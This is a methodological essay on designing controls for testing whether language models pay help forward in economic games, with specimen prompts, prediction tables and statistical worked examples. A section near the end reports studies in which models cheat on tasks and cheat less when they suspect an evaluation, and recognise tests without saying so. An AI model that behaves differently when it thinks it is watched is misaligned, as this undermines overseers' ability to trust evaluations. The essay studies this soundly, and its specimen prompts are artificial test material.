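> Stage 2. Player K has left and will not return. You have no partner. You can pay 4 tokens for a 50 percent chance of receiving 8, or keep them. Answer with one word: PAY or KEEP.

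The gamble returns on average exactly what it costs, so an agent that cares only about its expected number of tokens has no reason to prefer either answer. If K's help makes the agent pay more often here too, the effect isn't specific to helping. The cause could be a mood-like shift or a preference for the word "PAY" left over from Stage 1. Using new labels would remove the second possibility.

A solitary task is useful only if emotional content can influence it. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards pay best. Induced emotions had no stable average effect; in most comparisons, random variation between runs was larger than the effect of emotion. Single gambles with stated odds seem more sensitive to emotion, since Tak and colleagues found that fear nearly eliminated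 gambling and anger increased it.

Runs that combine the gamble with the pleasant and unpleasant passages would show whether such content changes how often the model under test gambles. If the passages have an effect but K's help does not, mood-like priming is a less likely explanation for the help that R receives. If neither has an effect, the gamble was probably the wrong task for this test.

### How one helpful act teaches a norm

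Norm learning can produce a large carry-over effect in an agent that reasons well and has no interest in returning favours. Suppose the agent knows that players come from one of two groups. In the generous group, 80 percent of players help strangers, compared with 20 percent in the selfish group. The agent initially considers both groups equally likely, so it expects half of all players to help.

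Then K helps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is generous becomes:

P(generous | K helped) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The chance that another player, such as R, is a helper follows from this:

P(R is a helper | K helped) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If K refuses, the same calculation gives 0.32, compared with 0.68 if K helps. K's one act therefore makes a difference of 36 percentage points to how often the agent expects everyone else to help. If the agent follows what it thinks is the norm, and helps R as often as it expects others to help, its carry-over effect will also be 36 points.

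How much the agent learns from K's choice depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. If the shares of helpers in the two groups were 60 and 40 percent, K's help would raise the expected share only to 52 percent and a refusal would lower it to 48, a difference of 4 points. An agent that meets K in an unfamiliar game, with no information about the players, is closer to the first example, and most prompts put language models in that position.

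R's likely behaviour can matter to the agent even in a one-way game, where R has no move. The agent might want to follow local custom, think that a person who would help others deserves help, or conclude that the designers of the session expect players to pay. In a simultaneous game, an agent that likes to cooperate with cooperators has a more direct reason to respond to K's behaviour, which is its only evidence of what R will do.

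### Telling the agent the true share in advance

The agent can't learn from K what it already knows. A sentence at the start of every version can therefore remove the lesson:

> Players K and R were picked at random from a pool of 100 players. When players in this pool can pay 4 tokens so that a stranger receives 8, 50 pay and 50 keep their tokens.

The experimenter can make this true by scripting 100 players, half of whom help, and drawing K and R from them at random. If K helps, 49 of the other 99 players are helpers, so the chance that R is one of them is 49.5 percent. If K refuses, the chance is 50.5 percent. The 36-point difference shrinks to one point in the opposite direction.

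Subtracting the carry-over effect with this sentence from the effect without it estimates the contribution of norm learning. An agent might ignore the sentence, so the experimenter should ask copies of the agent how many of the other 99 players they think would pay. Both helped and refused agents should answer about 50. If the helped agents answer 70, K's behaviour is still influencing their expectations, and the control hasn't worked.

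Running the test with different stated shares would also show how much the agent's giving depends on what it is told others do. Suppose giving rises by 30 points when the stated share rises from 20 to 80 percent, or half a point for each point of the share. A change in the expected share from 32 to 68 percent would then produce a carry-over effect of about 18 points. If giving hardly changes with the stated share, this kind of norm learning is unlikely to explain much of the carry-over. The stated share should be the same in the helped and refused versions of each comparison, because the number itself may affect giving.

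Tsvetkova and Macy distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people do, from an injunctive norm, which is what they ought to do. Telling an agent what share of people help settles only the descriptive norm. The agent could still infer from K's help that the organizers approve of helping, for example. It could infer the same from watching K help M, so using the observed-help control together with the known share can account for this too.

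An agent may also have learned from human writing that people who receive help ought to pass it on. Tsvetkova and Macy attribute generalized reciprocity in people to such an injunctive norm. An agent that follows this norm helps R because K helped it, which is generalized reciprocity, so controls should not remove the norm's effect.

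## Reading the controls together: a worked example

No single control can establish generalized reciprocity, because each one rules out only some of the alternative explanations. The table shows what should happen to the carry-over effect under each of seven controls if a single explanation accounts for the whole effect.

| Explanation | Balanced script | Swapped labels | Lottery | Forced help | Help to M | Known share | Pleasant text |
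|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized reciprocity | survives | survives | vanishes | depends on the definition | vanishes | survives | vanishes |
| Own-move persistence | vanishes | follows the label | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes |
| Partner-move copying | survives | follows the label | vanishes | survives | survives | survives | vanishes |
| Mood-like priming | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
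| Norm learning | survives | survives | vanishes | vanishes | survives | vanishes | vanishes |
| Windfall effect | survives | survives | survives | survives | vanishes | survives | vanishes |

A balanced script varies the agent's own earlier moves independently of its partner's. The swapped-label control exchanges the letters for paying and keeping when Player R arrives, so an effect that follows the label becomes negative. The other five controls use the one-way game, where persistence cannot occur because the agent has no earlier move to repeat. In these, a lottery replaces Player K's gift, a random draw decides for K, K helps Player M while the agent watches, the agent knows in advance that half of all players help, or a passage about a harvest replaces K.

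Some pairs of explanations differ in only one column, so leaving out that control makes them impossible to tell apart:

- **Persistence and copying.** In a two-way game, both follow the label. Only the balanced script separates them.
- **Reciprocity and a windfall effect.** Under Carter's definition, which doesn't require K to have had a choice, both survive forced help. Only the lottery separates them.
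- **Reciprocity and a norm about what the organizers approve of.** Both survive when the share of helpers is known. Under Stanca's definition, which requires K to have meant to help, only the help to M separates the two.
- **Mood-like priming and a windfall effect.** If the agent treats its own gain as good news but M's gain as no news at all, only the pleasant text separates them.

### The calculation

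In this invented example, an experimenter runs each condition 400 times. The agent helps R in 70 percent of runs after K helped and 40 percent after K refused. It helps in 50 percent of runs after winning the lottery and 42 percent after losing.

carry-over effect = 70 − 40 = 30 points

effect of luck = 50 − 42 = 8 points

part that luck doesn't explain = 30 − 8 = 22 points

The uncertainty of a gap between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is:

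standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For K's help, this is √(0.21/400 + 0.24/400) = 0.0335, or 3.35 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of 6.6 points either way. For luck, the standard error is 3.51 points and the interval is 6.9 either way. The two effects come from separate runs, so their squared standard errors add:

√(3.35² + 3.51²) = 4.86 points, and 1.96 × 4.86 = 9.5 points

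The part that luck doesn't explain is therefore 22 points (interval 12.5 to 31.5), so luck alone would be a poor explanation for this agent's behaviour.

Most of the 22 points come from the agent's response to help. Its giving rate was 20 points higher after K's help than after a lottery win, but only 2 points lower after K's refusal than after a lottery loss, so it treated a refusal much like bad luck.

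### When effects don't add up

Subtracting 8 from 30 assumes that good news adds the same 8 points whether it comes alone or together with K's kindness. That assumption fails when the rate of helping is already high, because effects in percentage points shrink near 100 percent. For an agent that already helps 90 percent of the time, good news that multiplied the odds of helping by the same factor would add less than 3 points, so subtracting 8 would remove too much. The invented rates are near the middle of the range, where this hardly matters.

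One influence can also reverse the direction of another's effect, as the stakes did to the effect of the personality instructions in the experiment by Han and colleagues. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the effect of the instruction differed by 68 points between the smallest and the larger stakes, with an interval from 62.5 to 73.6. Researchers therefore could not validly subtract an effect measured at one level of stakes from a result at the other.

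An experimenter can check for this by combining the two treatments, so that the agent first wins or loses the lottery and then meets a helpful or unhelpful K. If the effects are additive, K's help makes the same difference after a win as after a loss. With 400 runs of each combination, this check will detect only departures from additivity of about 10 points or more.

### Mixed verdicts

Suppose the experimenter also runs four other controls on the invented agent.

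| Comparison | Helps R after the good version | Helps R after the bad version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| K helps or refuses the agent | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| The agent wins or loses a lottery | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| K helps or refuses, labels swapped | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| K helps or refuses, share of helpers known | 68% | 42% | 26 |
| K helps or refuses M | 54% | 41% | 13 |
| The agent reads pleasant or unpleasant text | 48% | 45% | 3 |

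Copying accounts for half the difference between the results with the same labels and with swapped labels, or ½(30 − 18) = 6 points. Norm learning accounts for 30 − 26 = 4 points, and luck for 8. That leaves 30 − 6 − 4 − 8 = 12 points for reciprocity. The interval around this estimate is about ±10.7 points, so it barely excludes zero even with 3,200 runs.

A second route starts with K helping M. Watching this should produce copying, mood-like priming and norm learning, which together come to 13 points. The windfall effect is the effect of luck minus the effect of pleasant text, or 8 − 3 = 5 points. This again leaves 30 − 13 − 5 = 12 points. If the two routes disagreed by more than chance allows, either the effects would not be additive or the list of explanations would be incomplete. Subtracting both the 13 points and the full 8 would be a mistake, because it would remove the effect of pleasant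 text twice.

A fair report on this agent would give all the parts with their intervals, rather than a single verdict on whether it reciprocates. Bose (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* after repeating five classic psychology experiments on language models. Bose had planned to give each effect a single replication score, but published a grid of effects and controls instead, because the score hid the main finding that the effects responded differently to the controls.

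It takes more data to show that a control has no effect than to show that it has one. If the lottery's effect had been 6 points instead of 8, its interval would have included zero, but it would also have included 12. A better test for no effect is to choose a margin in advance and require the whole 90 percent interval to lie inside it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used this method to compare twelve models with people. With 400 runs per condition and rates near one half, the 90 percent interval extends 5.8 points either way, so even a measured effect of zero could not show that the true effect is within 5 points of zero.

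### Four hundred runs are not four hundred people

The intervals above describe the agent's response to one prompt. More runs would measure that response more precisely but wouldn't show whether it extends to other wordings. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

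According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), standard errors that ignore such grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more. If the interval in the example were three times as wide, it would extend 28.5 points either side of the 22-point difference and would include zero.

A simple remedy is to use many versions of the prompt, calculate the difference separately for each version, and treat each result as one observation. Suppose the 400 runs per condition cover 24 versions. Each version then has about 17 runs per condition, and chance alone would make the differences vary across versions with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the actual standard deviation is 30, the standard error is 30/√24 = 6.1 points and the interval is 12.7 points either way instead of 9.5. This wider interval accounts for variation between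 prompt versions, and around the overall difference of 22 points it still excludes zero.

Having very few versions causes a further problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual normal-approximation intervals can fail in small samples and with grouped questions, and recommends Bayesian models that include the grouping. Rounds of the same game are grouped too. Han and colleagues had 200,000 decisions but calculated their main intervals by resampling whole games, of which there were 10,000.

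### What averages over models hide

If one model's giving rises by 30 points and another's falls by 30, the average effect is zero. Opposite responses to the stakes partly cancelled out in the same way in Han and colleagues' data. Even closely related models can differ this much. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same company, cooperated in all of them.

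Models with similar scores can also follow different rules. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash have reciprocity scores of 86.3 and 83.3 points, but the paper classes Opus as a strict reciprocator and Gemini as a grudge-holder. A study should report the full set of controls for each model, because models may reach the same carry-over effect in different ways.

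### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Six controls on five models make thirty comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Researchers should therefore name the main comparison before collecting data and correct the others for multiple testing. Bin Tareaf used the Holm procedure, which would test the smallest of thirty *p* values against 0.05/30, the next against 0.05/29, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

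The plan should also contain the prediction table. Otherwise, researchers who see an effect vanish with forced help may be tempted to decide that reciprocity had always required a choice. They should also set the number of runs, the margin for "no effect" and the treatment of unclear answers in advance. Bin Tareaf put the plan online about three hours before the first run and disclosed that the scheme for grading claims was added later.

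A planned set of controls can leave out one that nobody has thought of. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten, which they all saw in the same order. In several models they agreed at once, always on the first name, which suggested that they were reproducing a known experiment instead of negotiating. When each agent saw the list in its own order, they still agreed on one name, but in the five models that had matched from the start this took 75 to 129 interactions, which showed that the shared order had hidden the negotiation.

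Option order also mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, where listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. An experimenter using the specimen prompt should therefore alternate "PAY or KEEP" with "KEEP or PAY".

### Agents that recognize the experiment

A model that has read about people paying help forward could act out the published result. It would help more after a gift and less after a lottery win, and new labels would not change its behavior. This pattern matches the reciprocity row of the prediction table, so none of the seven controls would reveal that the model was acting out the result.

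Recent models can recognize some experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) gave models the instructions from an economics experiment on asset prices, and o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 all named the original paper and its authors. None gave the correct figure for how high prices had risen in the experiment's bubbles. But such exact recognition may be unusual. In *CogGym* (2026), commercial models gave the exact title of the source study 3.26 percent of the time and open models 0.11 percent.

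Recognizing an experiment doesn't necessarily lead a model to reproduce its result. Two models in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) usually identified the trust game but failed to reproduce how people play it. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name a game did not predict any of its behaviour.

Naming the experiment in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task, but conformed 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some answers it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly changed. The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, so a prompt that tests generalized reciprocity should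 never include that term or "paying it forward".

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that doesn't know which experiment it is in may still suspect that it is being tested. The evidence on whether this suspicion changes its behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured made a substantial one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the agents' performance in opposite directions.

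A newer model seems more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task. The added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

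Reading the agent's answers won't reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy think tank's overview, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

If suspicion made an agent more generous by the same amount in every condition, it would cancel out of the carry-over effect. The greater danger is that being helped and then meeting somebody in need reveals the purpose of the test, while being refused help first doesn't. To check for this, researchers could adapt Hsu and Arnesen's method by telling some agents that the task measures arithmetic, others that it measures whether they pass on the treatment they receive, and the rest nothing about its purpose. If the carry-over effect differs between these groups, it depends partly on what the agents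 believe about the test.

### Disguising the game

The specimen prompt looks like an experiment, with its tokens, stages and lettered players. A disguised version could turn the same choice into office work:

> You schedule vans for Depot 12. On Monday, Depot 7 could give up 4 van-hours to save your drivers 8 hours of overtime, or keep them. It gave them up. Today, you can give up 4 van-hours to save Depot 31's drivers 8 hours of overtime, or keep them. Depot 31 has never dealt with you or Depot 7. Reply GIVE or KEEP.

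Disguising an experiment can remove some effects that depend on familiar material. When Bose named the Asch experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model conformed 46 percent of the time with the textbook lines and only 4 percent with invented strings of symbols. With the same prompts, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 97 to 86 percent. A model can still recognize the structure of an experiment when the content is new, so it helps to ask copies of the agent what they think the task is for.

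A realistic story also brings back motives that the specimen removed. The depots may belong to one company, Depot 31 may return the favour next month, and a good scheduler may feel obliged to protect its own drivers. Each disguise therefore needs its own pilot and its own helped and refused versions. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to combine the results, by fitting a model to an agent's choices under some descriptions of a game and testing its predictions on others. An effect estimated from the token game and two disguises should predict the agent's choices in a third disguise.

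### Whether the mechanism matters

Some researchers would object that these controls are unnecessary, because an agent that helps strangers after being helped is useful or harmful whatever produces the behaviour. Bin Tareaf describes a proposed "AI agent behavioural science" that studies what agents do instead of their internals. This approach is sensible for an agent in a fixed setting. If a company's agent will always see the same transcript format and the same commands, the 30-point gap is the best forecast of its behaviour there, and dividing the gap into parts does not improve the forecast.

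The explanations matter once the setting changes, because a developer who knew only the invented agent's original 30-point effect would predict the new effects wrongly. The effect falls to 18 points if the agent meets a partner whose commands have the opposite meanings, to 26 if it knows how many strangers usually help, and to 13 if it only watches one stranger help another.

Published results show the same problem. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that Llama 4 reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of human cooperation, even though it responded to its neighbours' moves differently from people. In Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other can reject it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, and people tend to refuse offers below about a third. When Bin Tareaf paid responders 40 points for rejecting, Qwen3-32B refused offers up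 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it more. Its threshold resembled a human sense of fairness, but did not rise to the 40 points that the new payoffs required.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the controls also measure only behaviour. They show which features of a situation the model's choices depend on, not what happens inside the model. A study needs more controls when its conclusion is meant to apply more widely, and a claim that a model "reciprocates" applies well beyond one prompt.

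### A checklist for published claims

A claim that a language model pays help forward is more credible if the study meets these conditions:

- The agent knew its partner was new, and could see how the earlier partner had treated it.
- The study compared help with refusal and with no earlier partner, and gave the agent the same amount of money in each case.
- The agent had no earlier moves of its own, or they varied independently of its partner's.
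- The effect survived new labels or a different kind of help.
- The effect was larger than the effects of equal luck and of watching someone else receive help, and the study gave an interval for each difference.
- The intervals reflect the number of prompt versions as well as the number of runs.
- The results appear separately for each model.
- The researchers chose the main comparison before collecting data.
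- The effect also appeared in a disguised scenario, and the researchers checked what the agents thought the test was for.
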